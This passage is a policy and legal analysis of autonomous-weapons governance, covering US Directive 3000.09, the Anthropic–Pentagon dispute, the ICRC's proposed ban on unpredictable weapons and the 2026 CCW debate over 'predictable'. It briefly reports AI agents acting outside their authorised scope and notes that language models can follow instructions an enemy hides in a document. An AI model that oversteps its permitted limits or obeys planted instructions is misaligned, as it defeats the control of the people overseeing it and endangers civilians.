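| Searching over towns | Yes, unless the first approval covered them |
| Letting the model adjust its own weights in flight | Almost certainly |

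The directive requires testing after every change, which in practice rules out weapons that learn during operation, though it doesn't ban them by name.

The service that owns the munition decides first whether a change is substantial. It submits weapons for review, and a working group of officials advises on doubtful cases only if a service asks. During a campaign, the service has an obvious reason to call the retraining minor. The reviewers could reduce this problem when they first approve the weapon by listing the targets and terrain that the approval covers and setting aside test images that the manufacturer never sees. A retrained model would stay within the approval if its mistakes on those images did not exceed an agreed maximum. Otherwise, it would go back to the reviewers. They would need to add new images as the enemy changed tactics.

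In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that limits repeat safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. The services may not repeat a review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. The limit on repeat reviews does not cover the tank-hunting munition. It would work badly for retrained recognisers in general, because testing may be the only way to find out whether retraining has created a new risk.

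### Waivers and monitoring

In cases of "urgent military need", such as a war that breaks out before the second review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. The service must still test the munition, review its legality, train its operators and allow for human judgement, but the three reviewers no longer check whether it has done so. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

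Congress has since added some oversight of waivers. Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report them to the congressional defence committees, identifying the weapon and stating the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Legislators can then ask questions or cut funding, but reporting a waiver does not itself block the weapon.

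Monitoring after fielding may be a bigger weakness than waivers. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

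These answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive, because the tenets come from a 2021 memo that the auditors did not regard as binding, the ten projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. Still, the retraining procedure starts only when somebody notices that the munition is missing tanks or hitting tractors. KJZZ also reports that the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

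### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to restrict how armed forces use its models. During contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the department not use the company's Claude language models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products, and he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The Arms Control Association reports that many federal agencies continued to use Claude in some capacity and that the dispute went to federal court.

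Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which allowed the department to put a language model in charge of an autonomous weapon if the weapon passed the tests and reviews. But the condition would have covered only Anthropic's models. The department could look for another supplier, and a contract with one company does not determine how well another company's model works.

NSPM-11 later gave the government more power over its suppliers. Contracts must prevent them from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the memorandum also covers material modifications to AI systems and requires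 testing for security and reliability. An army has good reason not to depend on a weapon that its supplier could switch off during a battle. The contracts should also let suppliers warn users immediately when they discover a dangerous fault, and get a correction approved quickly.

A company might refuse military use on principle or because it considers its models too unreliable. If the reason is reliability, the evidence about language models does not apply directly to the munition's recogniser, which only chooses among a few labels, so testers can count its mistakes. A language model accepts and can produce almost any text. Its answer may change with the wording of the request, or even when the same request is repeated, because many such models choose their words partly at random. It can also invent a fact or follow an instruction that an enemy has hidden in a document. The recogniser can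 do neither, though an unfamiliar angle or a coat of paint may make it choose the wrong label.

Language models can also carry out tasks in many steps, and errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Such behaviour would be a serious concern in a weapon that plans its own missions, but a program that only labels pictures does not plan.

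Both kinds of system learn from data and can fail when conditions change. A future munition might combine them, with a language model choosing where to search and a recogniser choosing what to hit. Its reviewers would need separate evidence about each part and then a test of both together, because a language model could send a good recogniser to a place where it performs badly.

### Should the policy set a number?

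Much of what the directive requires depends on the words "sufficient", "acceptable" and "appropriate", and it sets no numerical threshold for any of them. One can object that this makes the policy impossible to enforce. Two sets of reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results for the munition without either breaking a rule. Reviewers under wartime pressure could also lower their standard without admitting it, even to themselves.

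The usual defence is that no single number fits every weapon and setting. For recognition errors this is correct. Suppose the department decides that the munition may wrongly attack a civilian vehicle on at most one mission in 1,000. The error rate it can tolerate depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition sees:

| Setting | Civilian vehicles seen per mission | Highest tolerable rate of mistaking one for a tank |
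|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 0.1 (one every ten missions) | 1 in 100 |
| Farmland | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Town | 200 | 1 in 200,000 |

A universal limit of 1 in 2,000 would be 20 times stricter than necessary in the desert and 100 times too lax in the town. A limit suited to a small warhead would also be too lax for a warhead that could destroy a block of flats.

But this is an argument against one number for everything, and the department could set a number for each weapon and setting. In the example, it first chose how often it would tolerate a wrongful attack and then worked out the error rate. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but sets none, so any that exist must be in other documents. The reviewers could write a threshold into each approval, along with the conditions under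 which testers measured the weapon's performance. They could keep it secret from the enemy and still show it to the congressional committees that receive the waiver reports.

Test figures can mislead, because a manufacturer may tune its model to the test, and a figure measured against last year's camouflage may be worthless against this year's. A threshold also can't settle whether a particular attack is proportionate. It would mainly force reviewers to state how much risk they had accepted and let others check whether the evidence supports the claim. For the munition over a town, that evidence would have to include about 600,000 independent trials without a mistake. If the service couldn't produce it, the reviewers would have to restrict the munition to emptier places or approve a higher limit on wrongful attacks under their own names.

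## The Red Cross proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 lets American officials approve any autonomous weapon that passes its tests and reviews, at whatever level of risk they consider acceptable. The ICRC wants a treaty that would remove this choice for some weapons. Peter Maurer, then its president, announced the proposal to diplomats in May 2021. It has three parts:

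- a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", because of either their design or the way people use them
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people
- limits on all other autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) proposes that the permitted weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. States would also restrict the area, the duration and the number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Otherwise the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

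Laurent Gisel, the head of the ICRC's weapons unit, stressed to reporters in August 2026 that the organization does not want to ban every autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor, 2026). The limits it proposes resemble current practice, since armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians. An army whose drones already search for targets far behind the front would find these limits harder to accept.

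### From a doubt to a prohibition

In March 2019 the ICRC agreed with many states that weapons outside human control would almost certainly be unlawful by their nature. Few governments would have disputed that, and many had already said they did not intend to build such weapons. In its technical study of August 2019, the ICRC considered more realistic weapons. It found that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, and so doubted that anyone could use them lawfully except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". But it asked states only to agree on the type and degree of human control the law requires.

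In its 2021 position, the Red Cross responded to this doubt by proposing a prohibition. If all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, a ban on unpredictable ones must specify how much unpredictability is too much, and the position offers only the word "sufficiently". Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to what constitutes an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

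The legal paper, which the ICRC first published in October 2025, widens the prohibition. The ICRC's 2021 proposal required people to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects, and the paper adds its functioning. The paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, but elsewhere it gives the narrower example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. A weapon that recognises tanks using a model that stays fixed after activation fits the broad description but not the narrow one, so the paper leaves unclear whether the prohibition covers the most likely kind of machine-learning weapon.

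In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a draft ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC also asked states to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and to restore a rule, dropped from the draft, that limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC's statement to the treaty's review conference that November put more weight on human control. According to Yeni Şafak's *ICRC'den otonom silahlarda insan denetimi çağrısı*, the ICRC argued that the law already regulates autonomous weapons but that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Days later, Spoljaric (2026) raised the same theme at the UN Security Council in *ICRC president*. The ICRC still wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons, and Gisel repeated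 that proposal in an interview during the conference (reproduced in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*).

Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* reports that Gisel also mentioned recent tests in which AI agents exceeded the limits their makers set, and asked people to imagine such agents in a weapon. His warning applies to software that plans its own actions, not to software that only recognises objects.

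### From limiting an attack to foreseeing it

The ICRC spreads its legal argument over many pages, but it comes down to six steps:

1. An attacker must direct each attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects as IHL requires. An attack that does not meet these conditions is indiscriminate.
2. These duties fall on people. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful.
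3. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. No human decision need follow activation, so the user must make the legal judgement before then.
4. The user must therefore consider every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, and allow for changes that are reasonably foreseeable.
5. Nobody can do this without predicting what will trigger the weapon and what its strikes will do.
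6. Using a weapon without this foresight is "tantamount to blind firing" and so indiscriminate. If people lack this foresight even in the weapon's normal or expected circumstances of use, the weapon itself is unlawful.

The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. It treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, and compares this with a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine. This is sensible because a later starting point would leave nobody to make the judgement.

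The requirement to consider every strike causes more difficulty. The paper says users must "ensure that any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Taken literally, this would rule out any weapon with an error rate above zero, including artillery shells. Elsewhere the paper requires users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and its argument works only with this more moderate standard.

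The same reasoning leads to the proposal's other two parts, because a user who must judge a strike in advance needs targets whose legal status will not change before it happens. A tank will normally still be a military objective in 40 minutes, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A soldier's status can change within seconds, through a wound or a decision to surrender, so even a system that never mistook a civilian for a soldier could attack someone who had become protected. Armies also have no single agreed sign for surrendering, and some states treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

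The ICRC argues that a treaty against blind firing is needed even if the law already forbids it, because states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons and a treaty would give them a common answer. It points out that states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. States restricted anti-personnel mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but still had to negotiate a ban in 1997.

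These precedents support the ban on targeting people better than the ban on unpredictability. An inspector can establish by examining a mine that a footstep will set it off, but examining a weapon isn't enough to establish whether its effects are predictable, since that also depends on where somebody uses it and what they know. Other weapons treaties relied on features that people can count or check. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them, and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.

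### Why a commander may fire a shell that scatters

Ordinary weapons are unpredictable too. Gunners describe a shell's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shells land. Suppose the CEP is 50 m and the scatter follows a circular normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The chance that a shell lands more than r metres from the aim point is then one half raised to the power of (r/50)²:

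| Distance from the aim point | Chance that a shell lands further away |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 2 |
| 100 m | 1 in 16 |
| 150 m | 1 in 512 |
| 200 m | 1 in 65,536 |

About 94 per cent of shells therefore land within 100 m. Nobody knows where the next one will fall, but a commander can work out the risk to a nearby house before firing. If the house covers 400 square metres and stands 100 m from the aim point, each shell has roughly a 1 in 450 chance of landing on it. At 150 m the chance is about 1 in 14,500. Real scatter is less regular, because shells usually spread more along the line of fire than across it and misjudging the wind shifts the whole pattern. Still, gunners can measure the spread on a firing range and correct their aim after watching the first shells land.

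The ICRC's paper is weak where it discusses complex swarms. The ICRC says people can know how these swarms will perform only through probability distributions tied to the conditions they expect. It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate such a weapon's effects, and concludes that the weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But reliance on probabilities can't be what makes a weapon indiscriminate, because commanders also know where shells will land only through a probability distribution, and artillery is lawful.

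A better reason for concern is that the distribution of a learned system's errors may be unknown. Recogniser A's overall error rate could be anything from zero to 40 per cent, depending on how much fog there is. A commander who knows this and checks for fog is in much the same position as the gunner. But if the enemy has new camouflage on which nobody has tested the recogniser, the commander has no error rate to rely on.

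The errors also occur in different places. A shell's misses cluster around the aim point, whereas a recogniser can err wherever it finds something that resembles a tank. The munition that searches 100 square kilometres could strike anywhere in that area, which is about 800 times as large as the circle of 200-metre radius that contains nearly all the shells. Its user must therefore know about every farm in the search area, not just the few streets a gunner needs to know about.

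The law also treats the two kinds of error differently. If a stray shell hits a house, the damage is incidental harm, which the commander must weigh against the military advantage. If a munition misidentifies a civilian bus as a tank, the bus is the target, and no military advantage can make it a lawful one. People make such mistakes too, and lawyers generally ask whether the mistake was reasonable. A user who never found out how often the weapon misidentifies buses as tanks would struggle to show that the mistake was reasonable.

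Knowing how a weapon's errors are distributed is not enough to make it lawful. Suppose an army knows that exactly half of its rockets of a certain type land within 5 km of their target. If it fires one at a barracks in a city, the chance of landing within 500 m is about 0.7 per cent. The attack is indiscriminate even though the army knows the odds. The user therefore has to know the distribution of errors, and the errors have to be rare or confined enough for the place where the weapon is used. A frozen recogniser could meet both requirements in open desert and neither in a town.

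The ICRC makes a more useful comparison with guided bombs. To use one lawfully against an enemy with countermeasures, an attacker must know whether it is guided by satellite or laser, because jamming blocks satellite signals and smoke blocks lasers. The attacker does not have to calculate the bomb's flight. By this standard, the user of recogniser A must know that it fails in fog, but does not have to know why.

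### Hua, Schuller and Margulies

Some lawyers accept the rules on indiscriminate attacks but would allow more than the ICRC would. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Shin-Shin Hua (2019) disputes that human control must mean that a human must approve each attack beforehand. She argues that a machine-learning weapon may sometimes comply better with the law without that approval.

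A simple hypothetical case supports her view. A person approves an attack on a rocket launcher, and during the ten minutes before the munition arrives, a bus stops next to the launcher. A munition that can only carry out the approved plan will strike anyway, while one allowed to reassess what its sensors detect could wait or choose another launcher. Approval given under pressure may also add little protection, as the Tornado's loss showed.

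But the claim that a weapon complies better is itself a prediction, which someone has to support with tests in the conditions of use. The ICRC also notes that the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to choose another weapon if it would let a person step in and reduce the harm to civilians. Hua's argument is therefore strongest for attacks in which a person could not improve the decision. Missile defence at sea is the clearest example, and the ICRC's proposal would allow it without a person approving each shot.

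Alan Schuller (2017), a US Marine Corps lawyer, proposes a standard of "reasonable predictability" in *At the Crossroads of Control*. He argues that people must never in effect delegate the decision to kill to a computer. They can avoid doing so through programming alone, with no human involvement close to the moment of attack, if they can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. They do not need to predict everything else it does. For example, a munition might take an unexpected route and attack the third tank it finds instead of the first, but this would not matter legally if every tank in the area was a lawful target.

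Schuller's standard is close to the ICRC's "reasonable degree of certainty", but he has no general suspicion of machine learning. His standard also varies with the setting. In empty desert, a user can predict that the weapon will comply with the law while knowing very little about where the munition will go. In a town, an attack on a tank may be lawful on one street and disproportionate on the next, so the user has to predict the weapon's behaviour in detail. The weakness of the standard is that "reasonable" is as open to argument as "sufficiently", so a government that wanted to field a weapon could call its own predictions reasonable.

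Peter Margulies (2017), in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*, emphasizes supervision throughout the weapon's service more than what a commander knew before launch. Under his standard of "dynamic diligence", specialists would regularly assess whether the weapon complies with the law. As they learned more, they would adjust how operators work with it and change its limits on time and distance. He builds on command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates.

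Dynamic diligence suits weapons that engineers keep retraining, since a single approval quickly goes out of date. It would also make somebody responsible for the monitoring that several Pentagon projects apparently lacked. But it can correct an error only after somebody discovers it. Suppose a munition wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in 200, and investigators examine one strike in four. On average, they will discover the first wrongful attack after 800 missions, by which time there will have been about four. At 40 missions a day, that would take nearly three weeks.

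Command responsibility also depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. A munition can't commit one, so courts or legislators would have to extend the doctrine to cover a commander who failed to correct a machine. Margulies's standard works better alongside a test before launch than in place of it.

### A duty of explicability

Article 36, the British campaign group, has proposed a legal duty of explicability, which would require the people responsible for a weapon to be able to explain how it comes to apply force. Under Moyes's test, a user must state the conditions that will trigger the weapon. This suggests what an adequate explanation would contain, and the user of a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks might be unable to give one.

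The duty would fall on people, so an army could not meet it by adding an explainability module that highlights parts of an image. Experiments have also found that such explanations often fail to help operators catch errors. The army could instead meet the duty with a simpler target profile. For example, a weapon might attack only vehicles that weigh more than 40 tonnes according to a ground sensor and emit a particular radio signal. The learned recogniser could veto an attack but not start one. The user could then explain what triggers the weapon without explaining the network.

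A strict duty to use explicable systems could lead to more mistakes, because a recogniser that nobody can explain may be more accurate than a simple rule that everybody understands. For example, a rule that identifies targets by a weight above 40 tonnes would also select heavy lorries. A commander who replaced a well-tested recogniser with that rule could kill more civilians while believing the choice was right. Explicability therefore shouldn't outrank measured performance where testing has covered the conditions of use. It is more valuable where testing has not, because somebody who knows that a model recognises launchers by their wheels can foresee that it will fail on images taken from above.

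### What would satisfy a legal reviewer

States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must review each new weapon to determine whether IHL would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under the ICRC's proposed treaty, a reviewer would also have to decide whether people can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects.

The ICRC's proposed rule on use requires users to understand a weapon well enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. A weapon's reviewer must be satisfied that it is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use, and must repeat the review if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The paper does not specify an error rate, level of statistical confidence or method of testing.

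Two of the ICRC's more specific examples describe attacks it considers indiscriminate. In one, somebody activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the user does not know whether anything besides military vehicles could trigger the weapon. The second example matters more to a reviewer because it makes not knowing what could trigger a weapon a reason to reject it. The weapon's supporters would have to show what else triggers it, and the lack of any observed attack on a civilian vehicle would not be enough.

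A reviewer who applied this to three weapons might reach the following decisions:

| Weapon and intended use | What triggers it | What is known about false triggers | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar munition over open sea | A stored radar signal | Engineers can list the radars with similar signals | Approve |
| Frozen tank recogniser over semi-desert | Images that the model scores as tanks | Testers have measured them, but only in certain conditions | Disputed |
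| Recogniser that goes on learning in flight | Whatever the model has learned by then | Nobody can measure them in advance | Refuse |

The dispute over the frozen recogniser comes partly from the word "and" in the ICRC's formula. A weapon passes only if people can sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. A strict reviewer could therefore refuse a recogniser with an excellent test record because nobody can explain its answers. A more lenient reviewer could reply that "sufficiently" applies to explanation too, and that a record of when the model fails explains enough. The paper's requirement that users understand the weapon's sensors, target profile and risk of error fits the lenient reading fairly well, but its remark about weapons that incorporate machine learning fits the strict one.

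The lenient reviewer still has to decide which circumstances count as normal. Recogniser A would fail if its expected use included fog, but could pass if the army promised to keep it out of fog. An army could therefore get a weapon approved by describing a narrow use, then widen that use later. The treaty's other limits would make this harder, since they would apply no matter how the army described the weapon.

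Governments also carry out these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so two states could examine the same munition and reach opposite conclusions without either knowing why. A treaty could reduce this problem without setting a universal error rate. It could require each reviewer to record what triggers the weapon, which conditions the tests covered, the highest error rate consistent with the test results, and what the weapon does outside the tested conditions. A reviewer who could not fill in one of these entries would have good grounds to refuse approval.

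## The Geneva negotiations of 2026 over the word "predictable"

The CCW, the UN weapons convention, is the most natural forum for the kind of treaty the ICRC wants. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. The group left open whether the elements should become a treaty, but their wording matters because future negotiators would start from it. One of the most disputed provisions in the group's last week was whether these weapons must be predictable.

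The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) consists of detailed transcripts of that week, produced by speech-recognition software. The UN warns that they are not official records. Some delegates spoke through interpreters, and the software introduced further errors, such as transcribing the name of the campaign Stop Killer Robots as "Slovakia, Robert". The transcripts are good evidence of what each state wanted, but any single quoted word may be wrong.

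### From "anticipated" to "predictable"

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December, contains two provisions about foresight. One prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The other calls on states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of attacks. A related measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

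Both provisions on foresight concern whether the weapon's effects can be predicted, and the second also specifies who must foresee them. Neither requires anyone to foresee how the weapon's software will behave. The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" do not appear in the draft.

In January 2026 In den Bosch presented changes to observers online, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The group then met for a week in March. By the summer all four concepts were back in the draft, and France and Stop Killer Robots later welcomed their return. In August In den Bosch suggested two changes. He took out the qualifier "adequate" because some states found it ambiguous, and he extended predictability to a weapon's effects, which the earlier wording had left out. On 2 September delegates therefore had before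 them a provision that states should ensure two things:

- that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner
- that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable

Norway pointed out that "should" made this a recommendation, hoping to reassure states that feared new obligations. But Ireland had said the same morning that later negotiators could settle the choice between "should" and "must". A state that accepted the provision as a recommendation in September might therefore have to argue against it as an obligation a year later.

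### The exchange of 2 September

Türkiye wanted the qualifier restored because, its delegate said, "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Read literally, the provision might seem to require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one with a human operator. Türkiye suggested "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible". France also proposed "adequately" or "sufficiently", and added that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in machine-learning weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also supported a qualifier that afternoon.

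Türkiye was right about the literal reading of "predictable", since no number of successful trials can prove that a recogniser will never fail. But people call a car's brakes reliable without meaning that they can never fail, and Norway argued that someone reading in good faith would not take "predictable" to mean certain. Adding a qualifier also has a drawback, because each government can decide for itself what counts as adequate. Australia's delegate had the best answer to this problem. She wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with IHL. A munition that users understand well enough for open desert could still fall short of that standard in a town.

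Other delegations had objections that a qualifier could not meet:

| Delegation | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, ICRC | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Add "adequately" | Keep | Add "adequately" | Add "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently" | Keep | Keep | Merge into "explainable" |
| India | Accept with a qualifier | Accept with a qualifier | Reservations | Reservations |
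| Israel | "Sufficiently", and not for effects | "Sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
| Russia | Define first | No objection raised | Define first | Define first |
| China | Delete | No objection raised | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Leave out | Assess by testing | Leave out | Leave out |

Delegates objected least to reliability, perhaps because testers can measure it by counting failures. India's delegate said that "explainable" and "traceable" were not terms of international humanitarian law and had no common interpretation, and that nobody really knew what they would require of a weapon's designers. Russia said much the same about predictability, but offered to work on definitions.

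These complaints had some basis. The British delegate explained that "traceable", as a technical term, usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to the person accountable for it. Pakistan wanted traceability because it would help establish individual accountability. India resisted the word, but in the same speech asked states to ensure "proper tracing" of weapons so that terrorists could not acquire them. Delegates could agree or disagree about traceability while meaning different things by it.

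The next day, however, Nottingham University's delegate offered a definition of each term. Reliability would mean the probability that a weapon functions correctly, and predictability would mean the ability to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. A state that objected only to the terms' vagueness could have started from these definitions.

The United States argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It proposed that states test the reliability of autonomous weapons so that people can understand what the weapons can do and what effects to expect "in different circumstances", and can use them lawfully. Reliability alone would be a poor substitute for predictability, since recognisers A and B had the same error rate but a commander could plan only for A's errors. The American wording partly addresses this problem, because people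 cannot learn a weapon's effects in different circumstances from an average error rate. The proposal would work if testers reported separate results for each set of conditions.

China objected on political grounds. Its delegate said that international rules should not reach too far into states' domestic affairs and should allow for different military contexts. This would be a strong reason not to prescribe how each army tests its weapons, but it is a weaker reason to delete "predictable", because the disputed provision specified a result and left the method to each state.

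### Israel and the older ban

Israel also objected to the ban, carried over from the December draft, on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It wanted to delete "anticipated" and keep only "limited", the term it found in the First Additional Protocol. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess collateral damage from the information available before an attack, but does not make a weapon's use depend on whether anyone can anticipate its effects. The delegate added that unexpected things often happen on a battlefield.

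The draft ban would not have made every surprise unlawful, because it applied only where people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects to the extent that international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. A gunner may not expect a particular shell to land far from its aim point but knows the odds of such a miss, whereas the user of a weapon with unknown triggers has no odds to weigh. Israel's reading of the law and the draft ban would therefore usually lead to the same result, except when a commander tries to assess a weapon's effects, finds that nobody can, and uses it anyway.

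The United States said it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but it opposed a separate prohibition because it thought existing ones already covered the matter. Austria replied that the paragraph had long been in the draft and fully reflected the basic principles of IHL. If both were right about the law, the ban would clarify existing duties without creating a new one, which is roughly what the ICRC wants from a treaty.

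### Pakistan's argument from control

Pakistan made the fullest case for the four concepts. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Elsewhere in the draft, states had to ensure that people determine, on the basis of anticipated effects, that the use of a weapon will comply with IHL.
2. People can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, so it must be predictable.
3. Their judgement means something only if the weapon behaves that way consistently, so it must be reliable.
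4. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigation. Nobody can establish what happened after an attack unless the weapon is traceable and explainable.

Pakistan called the concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. If the argument is sound, a state can't consistently accept the duties in the first and fourth steps while rejecting the conditions for carrying them out. Brazil similarly argued that predictability and reliability follow from the legal need to anticipate and limit effects. The ICRC called all four "bridging concepts".

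Pakistan's second step is sound if it is about effects, but it goes too far in requiring people to anticipate a weapon's behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a fenced depot contains only military vehicles and no people, and that the munition cannot leave it. The commander can't tell which vehicle the munition will attack, or when, but can still judge that the attack will be lawful. The commander needs to foresee the munition's behaviour only as far as the effects depend on that behaviour. In a busy town the effects depend on it almost entirely, so Pakistan's second step holds there as it stands.

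The third step uses "reliable" to mean consistent. In the more usual sense, an unreliable weapon can still be under control. Suppose a munition fails to explode three times in ten, and the failures are independent. A commander who knows this can send two, with a 91 per cent chance that at least one explodes (1 − 0.3²), and allow for the danger that a dud poses to civilians. The commander could not make this judgement if the failure rate were unknown or changed under untested conditions. Either would be a lack of technical predictability, so the third step mostly repeats the second.

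The fourth step treats traceability and explainability alike, though they are different. Suppose recogniser A mistakes a bus for a tank in fog and directs a strike on it. Investigators can establish who was at fault from records of the image, the weather, the model version, the commander's order and a test report warning against use in fog. They don't need to explain why the network made the mistake. If the strike had happened on a clear day, within the tested conditions, they might need an explanation to find out whether the manufacturer had trained the model badly. Because almost every investigation needs records and only some need an account of the network's reasoning, the case for including traceability in the text is stronger than the case for including explainability.

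The argument also leaves open how much predictability is enough. Pakistan addressed this question on 3 September, when its delegate said it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and would consider any qualifier. Its disagreement with Türkiye was therefore mainly about drafting. Pakistan disagreed more deeply with the states that did not want the concepts in the text at all.

A weapon can meet Pakistan's conditions and still surprise its crew. The Patriot computer applied fixed criteria, but the people who shot down the Tornado did not know that a descending jet would match them. The provision just before the disputed one called for guidance, training and instructions for those in control of the weapon. Pakistan's argument also depends on that provision, because predictability helps only if the person who decides on the attack has the information needed to predict what the weapon will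 do.

### Utrecht's way around the deadlock

Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, agreed with something on each side. Predictability is not a separate rule of IHL, she said, but the rules on proportionality and precautions presume that people can foresee the effects of attacks. She also thought it fair to complain that the four terms had uncertain meanings. Her solution was to put what each term requires into the provisions where it applies, and not to rely on a list of labels. Much of it was already there:

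| Concept | Where the draft already covered it |
|---|---|
| Predictability | The ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate |
| Reliability | Measures on stable performance, testing and bias in data |
| Explainability | The aim that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects, and training in its capabilities and limitations |
| Traceability | Barely covered; the paragraph on investigating incidents was the best place for it |

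She proposed filling the last gap with a sentence calling on states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. She argued that with that addition, the substance would survive even if the group never agreed on the four words.

Her proposal improves on "traceable" because it is much easier to check. An investigator can ask for a log and see whether it exists, whereas lawyers might disagree about whether a neural network is traceable. The proposal also avoids the confusion between tracing a decision and tracing a weapon.

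The exchange is less even for predictability, because the ban on weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate applies when somebody wants to use one. The disputed provision would have encouraged states to make weapons predictable during design and testing. An army that relied only on the ban could buy a thousand munitions before finding out that nobody understood them well enough to use them near civilians. Having already bought them, it would have a strong incentive to decide that its understanding was sufficient.

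Much would therefore depend on the testing provision. In den Bosch had dropped "realistic" before "simulations" because delegates disagreed about its meaning and because he wanted to avoid suggesting that states might use battlefields as test sites. Ireland, Australia and Mexico wanted realistic simulations back in the text, and Ukraine insisted that tests reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Utrecht's delegate warned that another deletion, of "variable" before "environments", would allow tests in only a narrow range of conditions. An image recogniser tested only on pictures taken from one angle, for example, can do well and then fail when the angle changes.

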